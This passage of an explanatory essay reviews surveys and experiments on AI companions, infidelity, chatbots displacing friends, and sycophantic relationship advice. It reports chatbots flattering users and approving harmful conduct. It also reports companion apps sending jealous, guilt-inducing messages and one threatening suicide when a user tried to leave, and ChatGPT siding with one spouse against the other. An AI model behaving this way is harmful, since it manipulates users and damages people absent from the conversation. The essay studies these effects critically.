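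| Behaviour by a partner | Share of singles who call it cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with someone else | 84% | Mendelson |
| Sexting with another person | 72% | VICE |
| Kissing someone else | 70% | Mendelson |
| Sending money or gifts to a cam model | 45% | Mendelson |
| Sexting with an AI | about a third | Mendelson |
| A romantic bond with an AI | 29% | VICE |
| Watching pornography | about a fifth | Mendelson |

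VICE describes the 72% as the share who would find sexting with a human a "dealbreaker", but in the survey's own results 72% is also the share who couldn't forgive a partner for having sex with someone else. The two numbers may happen to match, or VICE may have confused them. Mendelson gives no figure for sexting but confirms that there was wide agreement about it. VICE also says that 61% of singles see falling in love or sexting with an AI as cheating. This is roughly the sum of the two AI figures, which would be correct only if hardly anyone had chosen both.

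In the same survey, 29% of singles called a romantic bond with an AI cheating, but 54% said a romantic relationship with one would be unforgivable, about the same share as for a deep emotional bond with a person. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of singles couldn't forgive something they don't consider cheating. The wording may explain part of the gap, since a "relationship" sounds more serious than a "bond". But people can also find something intolerable in a partner without considering it a betrayal.

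Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that two in five singles aged 18 to 39 said they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Refusing to date someone doesn't necessarily mean considering their app use infidelity, but when Match asked singles directly in 2025, 40% said an AI boyfriend or girlfriend would count as cheating, according to Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*. Respondents to both surveys were single, so they were answering about a hypothetical partner.

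Other polls are much weaker. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of AI romance, cites an online poll in which 38% of 10,555 people said that dating an AI was cheating, but anyone who saw the poll could vote. Polls for two affair-dating services had opposite results. Global Dating Insights' *Survey* reports that 65% of 1,500 Indians polled for the app Gleeden called sexual intimacy with AI cheating. The Star's *Does flirting with AI count as cheating?* (2023) reports that 74% in a poll by Illicit Encounters, a British site for married people seeking affairs, said that time with a virtual companion was not cheating. The countries and questions differed, and both firms had an interest in publicity.

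### Jealousy of machines

The first experiments on jealousy over artificial partners concerned robots. In 2018, Jessica Szczuka and Nicole Krämer asked women to imagine their partner having sex with a robot. *Investigating the differences between females perceive same-gender and heterogender sex robots* (Li, 2022) reports that the idea upset women more if they already had a negative attitude to robots. In Li's own survey, women felt more threatened by female robots than by male ones.

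*Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, a 2020 experiment, compared a robot made only for sex with one made only for platonic love. Participants rated three statements about jealousy, such as "I think I would feel jealous of this robot", and said whether they would mind a partner using the robot and whether a partner would mind if they did. The blog Sex and Psychology reports that women expected to be more jealous than men did with either robot. Women also expected to be more jealous of the sex robot than of the platonic one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Men thought their partners would dislike the two robots about equally, but women disliked the sex robot more, so a man may misjudge how his partner would feel.

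In *Examining Relationship Jealousy Towards Artificial Intelligence Using the Response Escalation Paradigm* (2024), a study at Florida Atlantic University, participants read scenarios in which a romantic partner met a rival in virtual reality. The threat to the relationship grew over five stages, and jealousy grew with it, whether the rival was human or AI. At the first stage, participants were more jealous of the human. This fits the idea that an AI seems harmless until the attachment looks serious, although it is unsurprising that jealousy rises with the threat.

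These studies measure what people expect to feel. *Digital Lovers and Jealousy* (Prochazka and Brooks, 2024) came closer to present-day companions, with two experiments that included "virtual friend" chatbots of varying emotional ability, but it also measured anticipated responses. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured jealousy in people whose partners have an AI companion. Someone who finds the idea funny in a questionnaire may react differently to a partner's actual messages.

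### Whether a partner's hurt proves anything

Moraya Seeger DeGeare, a couples therapist quoted in The Star, says that if your partner would be devastated to hear how you are acting with an AI, "you're absolutely cheating". This test is simple, but it makes each person's fidelity depend on how easily their partner gets hurt.

Kim describes a Korean television item about a man in his forties who said "thank you, I love you" to a smart speaker after it found a song for him. His wife asked whether it cooked his meals or ironed his clothes, told him he should set up home with it, and walked out. She was evidently upset, and the marriage may well have had other problems, but he hadn't cheated on her with the speaker.

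Hurt can also come from an unreasonable demand. Some people suffer when their partner has friends, changes religion or earns more than they do, but their suffering doesn't oblige the partner to stop. *Sexual Jealousy and Sexual Infidelity* (McKeever and Brunning, 2022) describes jealousy as a response to the threat that a rival will take love or attention one feels one deserves, and that feeling can be mistaken. In *Is Monogamy Morally Permissible?*, the philosopher Harry Chalmers argues that if it would be wrong for partners to forbid each other new friends, those who forbid each other new lovers need to explain the difference. Someone persuaded by that argument could accept that a wife is in real pain over her husband's AI girlfriend and still deny that he has done anything to apologise for. People can also be wronged without being hurt, as Chloe was in McKeever's example, so hurt seems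 a poor guide to whether someone has been wronged.

That argument shows that hurt doesn't make an act wrong, but hurt can still be evidence of a wrong. Most couples never write down what they expect of each other, and they often discover an understanding only when one of them breaks it. Ruth's shock at finding a romance on Colin's phone would be some evidence that she had been relying on an understanding that ruled it out. The evidence would be stronger if Colin had known she was relying on it, let her continue and changed his password. Her complaint would then be about his conduct, and it would stand even if she were unusually jealous.

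Concealment isn't proof either, because people also hide things out of embarrassment or because they fear a partner who punishes them for small freedoms. But a couple can discuss what was hidden more concretely than whose feelings are reasonable. If a wife can't point to a promise her husband broke, or to anything he hid or withheld from her, she would be wrong to call him unfaithful, though she may still be miserable about his chatbot and may have good reason to leave him.

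## Whether AI use displaces partners and friends or makes them seem worse

Someone's chatbot use can harm their relationships without any infidelity. Suppose Colin used to ring his old friend Martin most Sundays, but now talks his week over with ChatGPT and rings Martin once a month. ChatGPT has displaced many of their calls. Martin will notice this, and may learn late that Colin's father is worse. It is harder to spot when AI makes a friend seem worse by comparison. Colin might ring as often as before but enjoy it less, because Martin interrupts, forgets what he heard last week and thinks Colin should visit his father more. Martin might sense some impatience or notice nothing, since people can hide mild disappointment in a friend for years.

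Displacement may be harder for a spouse to notice than for a friend. Ruth and Colin share a house, so they may spend as many hours together as ever, even if he works through his worries with the chatbot first and then gives her only a two-line summary. Counting those hours would not show that he confides in her less. AI use can also displace friends by making them seem worse, because people tend to call a friend less often when they find the friend less rewarding.

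To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people both how much contact they have with others and how satisfying they find it.

### Five experiments with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions in the largest of its five experiments, which together involved 3,075 American adults. The researchers built all the chatbots from GPT-4o and varied the instructions. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without instructions to do so, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral version's replies.

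In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would value different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

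| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from sycophantic than from neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | no clear difference | no clear difference |

People looked to those close to them mainly for understanding and recognition, and these were what the sycophantic chatbot supplied best.

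In the third experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about their situation. They discussed it with a chatbot and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected it to take more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The first result suggests that the chatbot made the confidant seem worse by comparison, and the second suggests that it displaced the conversation with them. Both effects were stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative (0.21 and 0.29) than when it was a romantic partner. Perhaps a partner is harder to skip because the problem often concerns them too. Nobody checked whether the conversations later took place.

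The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, who resembled the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that looked for flaws in their reasoning, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because flattery could do the most damage there.

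People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. This pattern is consistent with the sycophantic chatbot making other people seem worse by comparison without displacing them. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

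In the last experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose their chatbot's manner may therefore do little to help their friends.

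### How large the comparison effect is

The difference in satisfaction was 0.19 points (d = 0.20). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbots made no difference. Martin probably wouldn't notice a change that small in Colin.

An average can hide larger changes in a few people. If one user in ten had become two points less satisfied and the rest had not changed, the average would have fallen by about as much as it did, and those users' friends might well have noticed. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for groups who were hit harder, such as people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and didn't find any. They also point out that a small effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That gives developers a reason to care about it, but it doesn't make harm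 to any particular friendship likely.

There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is what it seems. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. One of their main measures, how understood participants felt by other people, hardly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. If friends had begun to seem like worse listeners, it should have fallen. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people judged their friends by how much better they were than the chatbot, and that the chatbot had caught up. Their statistical analysis fits this account, but they randomly assigned only the chatbots, so something else could have affected both the gap between friends and the chatbot and participants' social satisfaction.

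The figures of 5.51 and 5.70 are also for two different chatbots, so they don't show whether Martin would be better off if Colin had no chatbot. That is hard to work out from the group without AI, because its members filled in only the first and last surveys, whereas the researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly.

It is unclear whether the effect would grow with time. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm,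 humorous and apparently invested in the user. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. The feeling of being understood declined too.

Yet people became sadder when conversations with the chatbot ended, especially with the warm versions. Those versions also made them more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Someone might find that their husband enjoys such a companion less each month but still wants to keep it. Kirk and colleagues tested warmth, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement, which may explain why the feeling of being understood changed in opposite directions in the two studies.

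### Whether chatbots take time from other people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested how chatbots affect people's social lives by having 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to communicate by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

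By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every group had used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes. People often cite the finding that heavier users were lonelier and socialised less with real people. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone whose best friend had just moved away would have had both more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see.

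The factors the researchers randomised had modest effects. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those free to choose their topics, after allowing for time spent. People given an emotionally expressive voice socialised slightly more than those given text, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, a little less than Colin.

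Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively, treated them more as companions or shared more personal information with them tended to spend less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. The links with in-person time were weak, with standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one.

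The year-long study cannot show whether chatbot use rose before time with other people fell, because the researchers measured that time only in the second survey. Loneliness or a house move could have reduced it before chatbot use increased. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction can account for only some of the ways in which those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

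A trial published in November 2026 provides much stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socialising than the one-day group. They were also slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

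About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and most did not have an AI confidant. When describing what had changed, they said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and had turned their attention to being with others. Displacement may therefore have less to do with intimacy than one would expect. For example, a man might see less of his brother because he now asks AI about the boiler instead.

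An unavoidable weakness of the trial is that participants knew they had given up AI. Some may have made an extra effort to see friends during the fortnight, or reported feeling better because they expected to. The trial also can't show what would happen if someone gave up only late-night conversations with AI and still used it for help with spreadsheets.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that time with others didn't change. They compared people who had equally many conversations with two different chatbots, and both chatbots could have taken the same amount of time from friends. Zhao and colleagues could detect displacement because they compared using AI with not using it.

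On romance, Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, cite a 2026 randomised experiment, *Love, Actually?*. They report that for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion drew time and energy away from relationships with people. This is closer to Ruth's worry than a trial of productivity users, and it fits the correlations in surveys of couples, but it is unclear from "for some groups" how many couples it applies to.

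### Young people who use AI as a friend

A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries suggests that AI companions don't often replace friends altogether. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had used AI as a companion. At least 26% of respondents therefore had both, even if everyone without a strong friendship had used AI as a companion. That 26% is nearly four in five of those who had used AI this way.

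Respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The survey was cross-sectional, and Gallup's researchers say they can't tell why. Young people with friends they knew only online were also more likely to use AI for companionship, so AI may appeal to people who already look for company online. Most users didn't rate their AI friendship as high quality. The share who did ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common.

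A young person can keep a best friend but confide in them less. In a survey across 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is not surprising, since nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in. It would be more worrying if they were confiding less in friends they used to trust, but finding that out would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

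### Companions that compete with people

Chatbots can compete with friends by being available and agreeable, but some AI companions also produce messages that object to the user's other relationships. Knox and colleagues call this trait "high attachment anxiety", by analogy with people who are needy and fear abandonment. In their best-known example, from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose, who had said he was happily married, that he and his spouse didn't love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. They also mention Replika companions that said they wanted their users to date nobody else, and research in which companion apps commonly answered a goodbye with guilt-inducing messages or hints that the user would miss something.

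Chen and Hiniker give more detail from interviews with 16 young users and extracts from their chats. One woman's companion reacted so jealously to her boyfriend that she began to call him "my boy best friend" in their chats. When she went to visit him, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead and suggesting that it "could be better". Another woman's companion told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end their relationship, it threatened to kill itself.

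It is unclear how well this keeps users away from other people. The first woman visited her boyfriend anyway and disliked the messages. The second said she was scared to try an AI relationship again. A gentler approach may be more effective. A third participant had decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed it, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When another user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her and promised always to be on her side. A kind friend might say the same but would sometimes be busy, and the user might then have gone back to her parents to argue it out.

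Chen and Hiniker argue that these companions are "designed to hold onto users tightly", and companies have a financial reason to design them that way. One participant's arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. However, transcripts show only what a chatbot produced, not whether the company planned it. Knox and colleagues list several other possible causes, including training on stories full of jealous lovers and training that rewards a system for keeping people engaged. Users may also choose such characters. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". A person outside the relationship has the same complaint whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. A company can stop rewarding clinginess in training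 without much loss, whereas removing a character that adults deliberately chose restricts what they may enjoy.

An AI companion can encourage people to use it alone even if it never acts jealous. Knox and colleagues note that AI systems often work poorly with several people at once. If Colin's chatbot can't keep track of who is speaking, he'll get the most out of it when Ruth isn't in the room.

### When friends and family benefit

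A chatbot may benefit some users' relatives, most simply by making a lonely user less lonely. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, in which people who had been lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. A mother who feels less lonely may be easier company when her son rings, and he may worry about her less. But she may also ring him less often. The experiments didn't track users' relationships with their families.

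Users may also learn things from a companion that they can use with people. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their AI relationships had taught them new social skills. Someone who has never managed to say "I was hurt when you didn't call" can try it on a chatbot without risking a friendship. The same participants said they now expected more from future partners and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well. This comparison effect isn't obviously bad. If a woman has only known boyfriends who belittled her, a chatbot that listens may give her a fairer idea of what to expect, and a boyfriend who loses her because of it has no good reason to complain. The effect becomes a problem when no decent person could meet the new standard, such as being awake and attentive at three every morning. Participants also said they had become less interested in romance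 with people.

The third possible benefit is that partners and friends get relief from constant venting. One woman in the Elon University survey cried to a chatbot to avoid bothering her husband. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss their problem further. A sister who has heard about the same awful manager every evening for a year might be delighted. Another sister might feel shut out, because hearing about each other's troubles was how the two of them stayed close. The same answer on the questionnaire would count as a benefit in one family and a loss in the other, depending on what the sister wanted.

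Benefits and harms may also occur together. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments in which people felt closer to more emotionally intelligent chatbots and benefited more psychologically, but had less desire for offline relationships. The effects were stronger when participants watched a video and then imagined the chatbot sitting in the room with them. The experiments tested what people wanted shortly after an unusual experience, and they might have felt differently after hearing from a friend.

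### What a user's answers can show about a friend

No study described here measured the friends, partners or relatives themselves. This matters less for time spent together, because when a user spends an extra hour with a friend, the friend also spends that hour with the user. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that people around a user lose company and support if the user's attention goes to an AI. If Zhao and colleagues' participants reported their time accurately, their trial is some evidence of an effect on others too. It doesn't show that those people welcomed the extra contact. Some of it came from requests for help, and a colleague who had to check someone's figures by hand may have preferred that ChatGPT do it.

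Satisfaction isn't shared in this way, so Colin may enjoy Martin's calls less while Martin enjoys them as much as ever. The comparison effect would reach Martin only if Colin treated him differently, for instance by listening less or cutting the call short. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in the time participants spent with others, but they didn't ask anyone else how the participants had behaved.

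The researchers could have come close to finding out, because everyone in their third experiment had named a particular person they would normally confide in. With the user's permission, they could have contacted that person a week later and asked whether the two had talked and how it had gone, without saying which chatbot the user had been given.

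## Advice based on one side of a quarrel

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the chatbot usually has only the user's account. Its reply may change how the user treats the other person, who had no chance to correct that account.

Suppose Colin's father suddenly needs a carer, and Colin pays for one with £2,000 from the savings he shares with Ruth. She sees the payment that evening and shouts at him in front of the children. In this version Ruth has her own ChatGPT account, and she and Colin each describe the row to ChatGPT later.

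| | Colin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| What each one types | His father needed urgent care, he paid for it, and his wife screamed at him in front of the children. | Her husband took £2,000 from their savings without asking, though they had agreed to discuss anything over £500. |
| What each one leaves out | The agreement about spending | Her shouting, and two calls from him that she didn't answer |
| An affirming reply | He acted out of love. Her outburst was emotionally harmful, and he has every right to set a boundary. | He betrayed her trust, and spending behind a partner's back can be financial abuse. Her anger is healthy. |
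| A balanced reply | He must have been frightened for his father, and he can fairly object to the shouting. Did Ruth know about the payment, and do they have an understanding about large sums? | They had an agreement, so she has reason to be upset. Did he try to reach her first, and how would he describe the evening? |

The affirming replies leave both believing they were right. Colin typed that his wife had screamed at him, and the reply recast this as emotional harm and a need for boundaries, which are terms a therapist might use. When he reads it to Ruth at breakfast, she has to argue with what sounds like a professional opinion of her, based on an account that left out the agreement.

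### Missing facts, flattery and borrowed authority

An honest adviser who didn't know about the agreement could also have misjudged Ruth, but a good counsellor would ask for the missing information. Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, argues that the speed and structure of AI advice often reinforce a single version of events. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman called Claire recalls seeing ChatGPT threads in which her former boyfriend described her wish for more regular calls as a sign that the relationship was overwhelming him. "He would only tell it the bad things," she says. The article doesn't include his account, so hers is one-sided too.

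The user can't supply some facts. In an interview with Rubin, Ammara Khalid says people ask AI why someone "ghosted" them (cut off contact without explanation). Only the person who did it knows why, so even a confident answer is a guess.

Sycophancy is a separate fault from hearing only one side. If Colin had mentioned the agreement and ChatGPT had still told him he'd done nothing wrong, more information wouldn't have helped.

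Colin borrows authority when he presents the reply as the finding of a neutral expert. He is partly responsible for this, and he could do it even with the balanced reply by quoting only the part about the shouting.

A balanced reply can blame one person more than the other. If Colin had hit Ruth, a reply that took her side would be better than one that asked her how the evening had looked to him. Taking her side would not be sycophantic, because a fair judge would do the same.

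### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people. The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions (such as lying about having sent some documents), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and other users decide whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had found at fault.

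Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in a preprint with the same title. For the requests and the statements, GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly approving of what the user had done, declining to approve, or taking no clear position. The score was the share of approving replies, excluding those that took no clear position. For the Reddit posts, the models could give only a verdict of at fault or not at fault.

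On the general requests, the human approval rate was 39% and the models' average was 48 higher. On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases and the forum in none. The models approved of the harmful actions 47% of the time. News reports usually say that, overall, AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably means percentage points. If so, the models approved in about 87% of their clear-cut replies to the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

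For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies were clear-cut enough to count. Cheng and colleagues report that even with the other replies included, the models approved far more often than people did. The Reddit result is harder to interpret because every writer was at fault. A model that answered at random would have cleared half of them, and the test can't show how well the models recognise people who are in the right. Still, a writer who had behaved badly had about an even chance of being told they hadn't.

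Strangers on a forum may also be harsher than the friends Colin would have asked. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in the journal Science, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and they leave open whether friends would have judged differently. An uninvolved stranger is a fairer standard for Ruth than Colin's best friend.

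### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, for example over household responsibilities. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said it was wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

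Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, trying to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right by | Less willing to make amends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
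| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

Of the people who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source clearly affected people's willingness to make amends.

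The 10% fall is the result closest to everyday use. It amounts to about half a point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation. But nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also steered participants towards fairly minor disputes to avoid distressing them. The researchers measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they later apologised.

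The preprint also analyses what the two chatbots wrote in the live chats. The approving chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and raised that person's point of view much less often, in fewer than 10% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval leads users to focus more on themselves, which makes them less inclined to repair the relationship. That is plausible, but they didn't vary mentions of the other person separately from approval, so they can't tell which of the two mattered. It would be useful to know, because a chatbot could bring up the other person without telling the user off.

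Approval had more influence on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. People called the approving chatbot "fair" and "honest", and praised its objectivity about as often as others praised the disapproving chatbot's. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Reminding Colin that he is talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to help Ruth.

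### A study that found no extra blame

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues linked a sycophantic chatbot to lower satisfaction with other people. One simple explanation was that participants might have come to think worse of the people they had quarrelled with. The researchers tested this in a separate, preregistered study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and they were no less inclined to take that person's perspective.

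The results probably differ mainly because the two projects used different comparison groups. Rivalry between research teams can't explain the difference, since Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both projects. Suppose willingness to make amends averages 4.4 out of 7 after an approving reply and 4.9 after a disapproving one. If it also averaged 4.4 after a neutral reply, the whole gap would come from disapproval making people more willing to make amends, and approval would have had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so they can't rule this out.

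One study left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. Even without validating language, a reply that doesn't comment on a user's conduct can seem to approve of it. This complicates the other study, which compared a neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one. If participants took the neutral chatbot's replies as approval, the comparison would understate the effect of approval.

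The two studies also measured different things. Colin could become surer that he was right to pay the carer without blaming Ruth more for shouting. He could also understand her anger and still refuse to apologise. In addition, a study of 1,099 people could miss a small rise in blame, though probably not a large one.

The two projects had similar findings on the content of the advice. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral chatbot's, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on that advice. They also tended slightly to rate themselves above the people in their lives, but that difference could have been due to chance. One conversation may have little effect on a person's opinion of their spouse. Neither project studied people who return to the same grievance every night while their marriage is in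 trouble.

### Marriages that people say ChatGPT ended

*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, a September 2025 investigation by Harrison Dupré for Futurism, reported on more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key role in the end of their long-term relationships. Nearly all of them were going through a divorce, often with a custody battle. Futurism also reviewed chat logs, court records and messages between the spouses.

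In one recording, a married couple is in a moving car with their young children in the back. The passenger has asked her wife, who is driving, not to fight in front of the children. The driver takes out her phone, describes her complaints to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks for an analysis as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT answers aloud that most marriage therapists would probably consider the passenger's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. It calls her request not to fight "avoidance through boundaries". The driver murmurs agreement, and at one point the passenger begs her to keep her eyes on the road.

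The incident in that car shows all three faults. The chatbot had only the driver's complaints to go on, it agreed with them, and she had it speak for a profession whose members had never met her wife.

Other people described spouses who communicated through AI-generated text. One man said his wife now wrote to him about childcare and court matters almost entirely through ChatGPT, and that he felt "treated like an employee". One woman's husband sent her pages of output disproving things she had told him, and kept sending them after she asked him to explain in his own words what he had learned from them. According to one father, when his ten-year-old son heard his parents arguing and texted them not to divorce, the boy's mother asked ChatGPT to write the reply. Another woman said her husband had quoted ChatGPT to their marriage counsellor after the counsellor challenged him, and that he never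 went back.

These reports are second-hand and lack the accounts of the spouses who used the chatbots. Some of those spouses had accused their partners of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT. The partners deny it, and a reader can't tell whether the chatbot inflated ordinary grievances or helped someone recognise a real danger. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the advice to leave them may have been sound. Several people said there had been serious trouble beforehand, including substance abuse and disputes over how to raise the children. The investigation also sought out people who blamed AI, so it can't show how often AI ends a marriage that would otherwise have lasted.

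The recording is better evidence than the recollections because it captures what the chatbot said and how one spouse used it against the other. But the couple's marriage had been failing for months, and the passenger had already asked for a separation.

The father of the ten-year-old said that during the divorce he complained to ChatGPT in a rage after his wife broke an agreement not to make large purchases. It called her conduct manipulative and calculating and encouraged him to take legal action. The next day his lawyer told him the purchase was fine. "I just went down the same spiral," the father said. The lawyer had presumably heard only his side too, so a one-sided account needn't lead to bad advice. It helps if the adviser knows the subject and is willing to disappoint the client.

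### What couple therapists report

Couple therapists often hear from both partners, though only from couples who have sought help. In 2026, therapists in several countries described clients bringing AI into their disputes. The Canadian psychologist Lisa Rowbottom says in CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026) that she is seeing more people turn to AI during arguments with their partners. Hungarian therapists told the news site 444 much the same. According to Szabó's *A párkapcsolatokban és a magyar pszichológiai rendelőkben is komoly kríziseket okozhat* (2026), some clients ask ChatGPT to back them up in a dispute, and others have it write the message that ends the relationship.

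*Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (bdnews24, 2026) summarises interviews from The Independent in which psychotherapists warned that quoting a chatbot against a partner makes the argument two against one. The psychotherapist Elinor Harvey said clients had begun to mention AI much more often over the previous six months. Steven Buchwald, who runs a counselling practice in Manhattan, recommended that people ask the chatbot what they might be missing instead of who is right. Existing chatbots can answer that question, but people seldom want to ask it when they are furious.

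An AI-written apology can upset the partner who receives it. Devi Venashinee Muruges, a Malaysian counsellor quoted in The Star's *Confiding in code*, has had clients who received one after a fight and recognised it at once. They asked why their partner couldn't apologise without help, and some were also upset that the partner had typed the details of the quarrel into ChatGPT. Other clients use ChatGPT because they are afraid of saying the wrong thing, and end up sounding like it. An apology can therefore fail even if the chatbot has taken the absent partner's side, because that partner wanted evidence of effort.

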